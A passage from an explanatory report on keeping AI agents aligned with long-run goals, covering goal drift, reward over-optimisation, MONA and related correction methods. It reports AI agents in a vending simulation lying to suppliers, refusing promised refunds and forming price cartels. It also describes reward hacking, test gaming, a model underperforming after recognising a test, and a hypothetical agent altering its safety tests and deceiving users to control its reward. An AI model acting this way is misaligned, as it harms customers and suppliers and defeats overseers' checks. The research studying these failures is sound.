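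Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely. An evaluator who does not foresee the profits has no reason to approve the odd structure, and one who foresees how they arise will reject it. The danger is an evaluator who can predict the profits but not how they will arise. Lindner struggled to think of realistic examples with a single human judge, but accepted that an evaluator relying on a prediction market could be one. Some traders might spot the hack and bet on high profits, and the evaluator would see only the price.

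Filan replied that people often delegate in this way. An evaluator who approves a computer program or a subcontractor may know its goal without knowing how it will get there. Lindner conceded that he had no general solution.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general reason for concern. If an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent learns to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting the truth. For example, if a teacher always overrates lessons with diagrams, a tutor that has learned this habit gets more reward than a tutor that aims only to teach well. A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation. The agent may still have learned to predict their verdicts, and its behavior would reveal this only in that other situation.

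This result is a problem for both methods. Hindsight removes the mistakes that come from bad predictions, but an evaluator can still misread a good simulation. MONA limits how far the agent can exploit an evaluator's mistakes across several steps, but it does not remove those mistakes.

### Replacing the perfect evaluator

In the grid experiments, approval came from a computed ideal policy, which no real evaluator could match. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to imitate a worse evaluator, and the short-sighted agent then solved the task less consistently. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored good performance, in some settings without any hacking, but even longer horizons brought the camera trick back.

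*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal evaluator with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

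The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from results the MONA team released, so they confirm the original comparison without repeating the neural-network training. The learned evaluator prevented hacking, but the agent usually failed to do the task at all, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

Short training could explain much of the failure. The best run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. Heath's classifiers were also far simpler than a human teacher or a modern language model, so the experiment doesn't show how good an evaluator has to be for MONA to be both safe and useful.

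## Keeping language-model agents to a goal over months

Developers can also give a language-model agent its long-run goal in plain words, without training it on any reward for that goal. The hypothetical tutor's instructions might tell it to maximise what each pupil can do unaided a year later. Such an agent can fail because its owners wrote down the wrong goal, such as the number of exercises solved, or because it loses track of the right one. After forty sessions, its context (the text it can see while it works) may contain one sentence about next year and thousands about tonight's homework. Reminders may help the agent return to a good goal, but if the goal is wrong, they make the agent pursue it more faithfully.

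### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from its original objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in language models that managed a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The stocks fell into two groups, each serving only one of these goals.

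In one experiment, the agents traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving messages that favoured the other goal. They read news articles about more successful competitors and emails from stakeholders who disliked the fund's direction, but no message ordered them to change their goal. In a goal-switching experiment, Arike and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to minimising emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size, and the researchers scored its next ten quarters.

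One score covers what the agent does with its money:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks suited to its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A separate score for inaction compares the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal with the same share in the baseline. If these shares are 45% and 5%, the score is 0.4.

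The table shows how the four models performed. The short prompt stated only the goal, while the explicit prompt called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal completely.

| Model | Action score under pressure (short prompt, profit goal) | After a temporary goal (explicit prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Always bought the right stocks, rarely failed to sell the old ones |
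| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mostly bought the right stocks but kept many old ones |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst with the short prompt but the best with the explicit one. The short prompt was probably too ambiguous. A fund manager who hears that investors want lower emissions may reasonably consider this, even if the job description mentions only profit. The messages were also most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that a change would help pension funds. So the scores above 0.9 probably overstate how far the agents drifted from their goal.

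Goal switching is better evidence, because the instructions were explicit and most agents still drifted. Context length doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also gets a high drift score, even if it hasn't adopted another goal.

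### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. But only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered when the models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and could see its whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly.

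In the hardest test, each model took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 quarters and then failed for another ten to return to the goal of profit. Only GPT-5.1 reliably moved the whole fund back to that goal within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money for profit but didn't sell the old environmental stocks. An owner who asked these agents about their goal, or looked only at their latest purchases, could have missed the problem.

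Obedience to the system prompt did not predict resistance to drift. Menon and colleagues also gave agents a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had readily inherited drift from GPT-4o mini.

The effect of inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Another experiment used a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifts from its instructions here is arguably behaving better. A low drift score shows that an agent is following its instructions, so it is desirable only if those instructions are good.

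### Running a vending machine for a year

Simulated businesses test agents over longer periods. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) started this line of work by having language models run a simulated vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them.

Early models could fail badly. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its orders had arrived when they had not, so it couldn't restock the machine. It then searched the web for emergency contacts, emailed an "executive team" and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported unauthorised charges. The agent started from a false belief about a delivery and built one mistake on another, rather than taking up a competing goal as the fund managers did. Backlund and Petersson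 found no clear link between such failures and when the context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

The testing company Andon Labs now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with \$500 and has a year to make money from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays \$2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock and customers' goodwill don't count.

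The newest models usually stay in business and make a profit. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of \$15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached \$16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. An earlier leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had made \$8,017. Andon Labs says the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. It estimates that a good strategy could make about \$63,000, so the best agents earn about a quarter of that. Since these agents no longer stop functioning properly halfway through the year, most of the gap is probably due to a lack of business skill.

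Small differences in rank mean little. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that runs vary by chance because language models also write the suppliers' replies. Claude Opus 5's average of \$11,182, for example, has a margin of about \$2,100 either way.

An agent can also do badly because it recognises the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with \$9,628. 新智元 reports that it recalled the benchmark's paper and correctly suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of the test. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution.

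Real markets are even harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with \$1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the trial began on 30 November 2026 and that all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$203 |
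| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$256 |

The model that sold nothing came first, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Few new businesses recover their starting costs in 77 hours, so the ranking is a better measure of how little each model spent than of its ability to build a profitable company.

### Profit at the expense of suppliers and customers

Some successful agents in the vending simulation treated customers and suppliers badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, adds that the model got a 40% discount from a supplier by saying it was an exclusive customer ordering more than 500 units a month, when it was also buying from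 competitors.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares profit and conduct across several models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. Some of the conduct in the table comes from a version of the simulation where several agents compete at the same location.

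| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

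In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying prices about 21% lower than it really had.

The most profitable agent in the table was also the most honest, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. Deception may still raise a given agent's score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but versions of a model differ in many ways besides honesty. A better test would compare runs of the same model with and without a rule against lying.

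All of this misconduct comes from a goal that leaves out fair treatment of suppliers and customers, not from goal drift. An agent that withholds refunds is closely following its system prompt, under which only its bank balance counts.

### Restating the goal

Explicit instructions have the best evidence of the measures developers use to keep agents to a goal. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, such instructions nearly eliminated drift under pressure in all four models. When Menon and colleagues told agents explicitly that the budget they had to use included the stocks they already held, GPT-5-mini recovered fully from inherited drift, but the instruction made little difference to most other models.

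Explicit wording is less effective when an agent has to break a habit. All four agents in Arike and colleagues' goal-switching experiment had the explicit prompt, and three still drifted substantially. Both studies changed the instructions at the start of a run, so they don't show whether it helps to repeat the goal every week. It might, since GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because Sonnet's reasoning kept referring to the goal. But most of these differences were not statistically significant.

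Wording that prevents drift can also make a bad goal more harmful. Telling an agent to ignore emissions completely keeps it from drifting towards lower emissions, but it also stops the agent from considering something its owners may care about. The tutor's owners could write that only long-term skill matters, and then find that the tutor is impatient with a pupil who is upset.

### Written plans and memory

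Agents in long runs have to keep written notes because their context can't hold everything they write. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent in *Vending-Bench 2* writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a year, while its context holds about 69,000, roughly a thousandth of the total. The simulation deletes older text automatically. Andon Labs gives agents tools for notes and reminders, which the company considers better than those in the original benchmark. Later models also do much better, but the models, the rules and the tools all changed, so the improvement doesn't show how much the notes contribute. Measuring their contribution would require runs of the same model with and without notes.

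An agent's notes can preserve bad decisions. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent that rereads such a policy every day may follow it long after the reasoning behind it is no longer in its context. Menon and colleagues' experiments suggest a similar danger when one agent hands work to another, because agents given whole histories inherited drift. A brief handover that states the goal and the current position, without the previous agent's reasoning, might carry over less drift, but that is an untested guess.

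### Reviews against the long-run goal

An agent can also stop at set times to compare its recent work with its long-run goal. This might have helped the fund managers who bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, because a review of the whole portfolio would have drawn their attention to the old holdings. There seem to be no controlled experiments on scheduled reviews, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

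The result of a review also depends on the standard used. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing its work at the end of a simulated year, listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. It was right as measured by the bank balance, so more frequent reviews would presumably have led it to refuse refunds sooner.

A vending agent has good feedback because it can check its bank balance on any day of the year, and its final balance is its score. The tutor, by contrast, would have only early signals to go by, such as solved exercises and pupils' ratings, even if it kept its long-run goal at the top of its notes and reviewed its work every Friday.

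## Limiting optimisation and correcting the objective over time

The owners of the hypothetical tutor can optimise less strongly for its imperfect early signals, so that the tutor stays close to behaviour they already trust, or they can keep correcting the signals as evidence comes in.

### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a proxy before it does harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers and used these as proxies. They then optimised each proxy with reinforcement learning or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

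They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. If $d$ is its square root, the true score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the early gains and $\beta$ determines how soon they reverse. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

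| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and a very long search loses a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit well when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the harm from over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their true score peaked at about the same divergence from the starting model. Penalising this divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

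An owner who sees only the proxy score can't find the peak. The curves also leave out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want, including a tutor's effect a year later.

Distance from the starting model is a crude guide to where a proxy fails. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted a model's answers during training by whether the reward model's training data supported every token. The reward model picked the better answer in 75.9% of comparisons for supported answers and 58.1% for the rest. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues therefore give every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leave the other values unchanged. This lets the model move far from its starting point as long as it stays where the reward model has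 data. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimisation better than the alternatives, but it can protect long-run value only if the reward model learned from long-run results.

### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring share of actions instead of taking the top one. Suppose teachers have written 1,000 lesson plans. For 999 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and these scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan, which gets pupils to copy out answers, has the highest proxy score but a true value of −100.

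| Pick at random from | Chance of the bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| Top half | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| Top tenth | 1% | 8.4 |
| Top hundredth | 10% | −1.0 |
| Top plan only | 100% | −100 |

Picking at random from the top share $q$ of plans makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from picking any teacher's plan at random. This limit applies to every kind of harm, including unmeasured harm that appears a year later. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since choosing the best of ten random plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking likewise recommends controlling how heavily the proxy influences the choice between candidates, rather than searching harder.

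The guarantee depends on the plans the quantilizer starts from. If ordinary lessons already do some slow damage, picking from the top tenth could multiply it by ten. Small risks also add up over many lessons. Over 100 lessons, the chance of using the bad plan at least once is 63% with the top tenth, compared with 10% for plans picked at random. The owners also have to choose $q$ without knowing how common bad plans are, and in this example setting $q$ to one in a hundred is worse than no optimisation at all.

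### A stopping point for each metric

When a reward combines several metrics, each may stop tracking quality at a different point, so stopping the whole run early may not suit them all. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the value at which a metric stops being useful its proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined a metric that compared the wording of the model's reply with a human's and one that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for the true objective.

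When they trained on either metric alone, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both metrics, and its highest point was not at the two separate proxy points. This is what one would expect if the metrics overlap. Suppose a tutor is rewarded for $x$ units of hints and $y$ units of worked examples, and the quality of the lesson is

$$x + y - \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac12 xy.$$

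The last term is there because both kinds of help leave the pupil with less to work out. If the tutor gives only hints or only worked examples, the best amount is 1 unit, which gives a quality of 0.5. Providing 1 unit of each also gives 0.5, so owners who set each threshold separately would gain nothing from the second kind of help. The best combination is two thirds of a unit of each, which gives 0.67.

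The best-performing method of Moskovitz and colleagues makes staying close to the starting model the main objective, and requires each metric to reach its threshold $\theta_i$ exactly. In effect, the reward is

$$R = \xi_1 R_1 + \xi_2 R_2 - (\text{divergence from the starting model}).$$

Training raises the weight $\xi_i$ while metric $i$ is below $\theta_i$ and lowers it while the metric is above $\theta_i$. The weight can become negative, which penalises the model for overshooting.

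The pull towards the starting model can help protect attributes that the reward leaves out, which a cap on the reward can't do. In the recommender example with four attributes, a cap of 10 points on revenue and engagement quality gave the same reward to $(5,5,5,5)$ and $(5,5,0,0)$. If the system instead has to bring both metrics to 5 while staying as close as possible to its start at $(1,1,7,7)$, it ends at $(5,5,5,5)$, the best state available.

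This method and a similar one beat training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find the best fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds. This method also stayed more stable when they trained three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower did worse, and so did thresholds from each metric alone. A third method, which maximised the metrics but kept them under their thresholds, did not do as well, probably because its training was less stable.

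A variant finds the thresholds during a single run by occasionally checking true quality and adjusting them. It saved a lot of computation, though it sometimes settled on a suboptimal pair of thresholds. The evidence covers one small model, one task and two metrics, and the range of workable thresholds was narrow enough that the search might have started near a good pair by luck. All versions need some access to the true objective, and Moskovitz and colleagues call this the method's main weakness.

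### When less capability gives a better result

Gao and colleagues' curves show modest losses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would cause far larger losses if it maximised a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

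Their model compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises a random reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V$, set between the values these two agents achieve.

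The main theorem gives the least information about people's true objective that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(V \,\|\, v).$$

Here $v$ is close to zero, slightly above the expected result of maximising a random reward. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of success are $V$ and $v$, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. Because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, they have to describe roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes as alternatives.

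With $V = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so no company could collect that much data from such choices. But 290 megabytes is tiny compared with the text a large language model learns from, some of which is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues imagine much larger numbers for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured either factor for a real system.

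The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value. They argue that just as much information is still required, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If each outcome instead had its own independent one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, a group of a billion outcomes would contain at least one reachable outcome 63% of the time, and $1/p$ would drop from a billion to 1.6. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere between these two cases, so the strength of the warning depends on how closely the reachability of similar outcomes is linked.

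A further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting optimisation. The agent maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy minus its policy's divergence from the best policies available without any information. However little information the designers can supply, there is a proxy and a positive $\lambda$ with which the agent does better than those policies. The only substantial condition is that some of those policies turn out better than others in the real world.

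Goldilocks' Law is encouraging but weak, because it provides no way to find $\lambda$, estimate the gain, or tell whether a company's existing proxy is one of those that work. The catastrophe theorem covers only agents that know their environment and maximise the proxy exactly. Most deployed models are frozen after a limited amount of training, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe. The theorem also excludes rewards for the actions themselves, such as an evaluator's approval of each step.

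### Changing which attributes the reward includes

If the system settles down, optimising a fixed proxy eventually drives the attributes it omits to their lowest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a setting in which a human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off.

Correcting the objective over time does not by itself guarantee an increase in true utility. A system could destroy an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the human can react, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which takes resources from unrewarded attributes only to use them for rewarded ones. The human rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility an attribute currently adds per unit of resource.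 Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy then also increases true utility. The human repeats the process as the state changes, and can keep gaining until the sensitivity of an unrewarded attribute matches that of the rewarded ones.

This process never makes things worse but may stop short of the best state. Reaching the best state requires the stronger assumption that the system leaves all unrewarded attributes unchanged. The human then always rewards the most sensitive attribute together with the least sensitive one. In the recommender example, suppose revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being start at $(1, 4, 5, 7.6)$.

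| Rewarded pair | Resulting state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (1, 4, 5, 7.6) | 17.6 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.4, 4, 5, 5.4) | 19.9 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | (5.4, 4.8, 5, 4.8) | 19.97 |

Further rounds bring true utility ever closer to the maximum of 20. Two attributes at a time are enough, even though there are four.

However, the human has a demanding job. Both rounds in the table reward well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure. Even to leave well-being out of the reward safely, the human has to know how much it matters in the current state. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think it is difficult to leave a large and partly unknown set of attributes untouched.

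### Choosing which outputs the experts check

Owners can also correct a proxy by having experts check some of the system's outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the experts should check. Developers often choose from the current model's typical outputs. But an AI judge may be accurate on those and badly wrong about a few rare ones, and training on its scores will make the rare ones common.

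Their method, envelope sampling, looks for outputs that training might lead to:

1. Find the model that would result from training on the judge's current scores.
2. Consider every reward that is close to the judge's, and the model that training on it would produce.
3. For each output, take the highest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Rescale these probabilities so that they sum to 1, and draw outputs from them for the experts to label.
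5. Correct the judge with the labels, then train the original model on the corrected judge.

In practice, a formula for the third step uses only the probabilities from the first, so nobody has to train all those models. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, and owners usually can't check this.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had made them up. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge's scoring instructions using just eight labelled notes, then trained the model on the new scores.

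| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score rose in both cases, so it would not have shown the difference. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but raised the notes' quality by only 0.007. A version of GPT-5.6, rather than doctors, produced the quality scores and labels, and another version rewrote the judge's instructions. Doctors might have disagreed with both.

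The other experiment used trivia questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. This rose to 37.7% after Dandapanthula and colleagues optimised the model against a judge instructed to favour agreement. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all the labels were for correct answers. After 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling, it was 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

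That ratio of about 31 is close to what the theory predicts. If all the bad outputs together have a probability of $\epsilon$, ordinary sampling needs about $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels, which is about 32 when $\epsilon$ is 0.031. But the set-up was very simple, with two possible answers to each question and labels that replaced the judge's scores exactly. It isolates the effect of choosing better examples and leaves out the harder problem of getting a judge to generalise from them.

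### Real-world signals and user feedback

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more continuous form of correction in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn mainly from signals in the world, such as exam results, health measurements or energy use. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward, and feedback from the user would adjust the combination. An agent that helps someone get fit might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user became exhausted and complained, the network could give more weight to sleep. They hope people would notice a bad reward and correct it gradually before it did serious harm, though they accept that this can't guarantee perfect alignment.

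Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same year that the proposal leaves the central alignment problem unsolved. If an agent's reward depends on what users tell it, a sufficiently capable agent can gain by deceiving or pressuring them. It would also have a reason to hide any plan that might lead them to change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their model that this interference does not occur. The objection is less pressing for current tutors than for much more capable agents, but the GPT-4o update showed that a model can win approval through flattery without an elaborate plan.

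The proposal also doesn't remove the delay in feedback for the hypothetical tutor. The best real-world signal would still be an exam a year later, and a pupil's complaints before then would mostly be about how the lessons felt.

### When the correcting evidence takes a year

Frequent correction is valuable, but long delays before results arrive limit how often it can happen. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to calculate that the true score rises by $\beta d \log k$ if developers collect new feedback and retrain the reward model $k$ times along the way. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36 at $d = 2.7$. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 2.30, and four rounds give 3.24. If each round has to wait for a year's results, four rounds take about four years. This extrapolation assumes every round behaves like the first,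 and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

Delayed measurements are an even bigger problem when the owners correct the system by changing which attributes it rewards. Suppose the recommender takes six months to move from $(1,1,7,7)$ to its best state at $(5,5,5,5)$, and measurements of well-being arrive a year late. The owners then find out in month 18 that they should have changed the reward in month 6, and by then the system may have used up nearly all the diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee limits how far the system can move between corrections. If the owners still make weekly corrections but their information is a year old instead of current, the system has to change about 53 times more slowly to stay within the same limit.

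Thresholds are easier to set from old data than to adjust during training. The tutor's owners could use last year's pupils to estimate how many hints help before they start to hurt, and apply that limit immediately. A search that adjusts the thresholds during training would have to wait a year for each check. But last year's limit may be wrong for a tutor that gives a different kind of hint. Limiting optimisation keeps the tutor closer to last year's version, which makes last year's results more relevant.

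Envelope sampling worked with eight notes because a reader can compare the vital signs with the conversation and see at once that the model invented them. One pupil's result after a year, however, is almost no evidence of how good one lesson was. The owners could use the same idea to choose which teaching styles to follow up for a year, such as those that training would make much more common, but they would need many pupils for each style.

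A quantilizer can run without using results that arrive late. If its owners already know that teachers' ordinary lessons do pupils little harm over a year, the limit on harm applies from the first day. In exchange, they give up better lessons that teachers would almost never write.

### Long-run holdout groups

A holdout group, like the holdback that Zito and colleagues recommend, keeps the old version while everyone else gets the changes. Comparing the two groups provides evidence of the changes' long-term effects, as Facebook's two-year comparison of rankings did, but the evidence doesn't arrive any sooner.

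Holdouts are particularly good at detecting many small harms that add up. Suppose the owners make 25 changes in a year, and each lowers pupils' later skill by 0.01 standard deviations. By the $8/d^2$ rule, detecting the effect of one change requires 80,000 pupils per group. If the effects are additive, the holdout group's later skill will be 0.25 standard deviations higher than the other pupils', a difference that requires only 128 pupils per group to detect.

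The comparison would not show which changes caused the harm. To narrow it down, the owners could start a new holdout group every quarter and keep each group on the version in use when it started. Successive groups would then differ by about six changes, or 0.06 standard deviations, and the owners would need a little over 2,000 pupils in each.

Both groups have to take the same test without the tutor, because practice scores and repeat visits can hide the harm. Pupils in the holdout group may also start using other AI tools, and keeping them on the old version is hard to justify if the new one is better.

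A holdout also produces a measurement that people can try to improve. If a team's bonus depends on how much the new tutor outperforms the old one, the team can earn it by neglecting the old one. The owners could guard against this by having someone outside the team maintain the old version and run the test.
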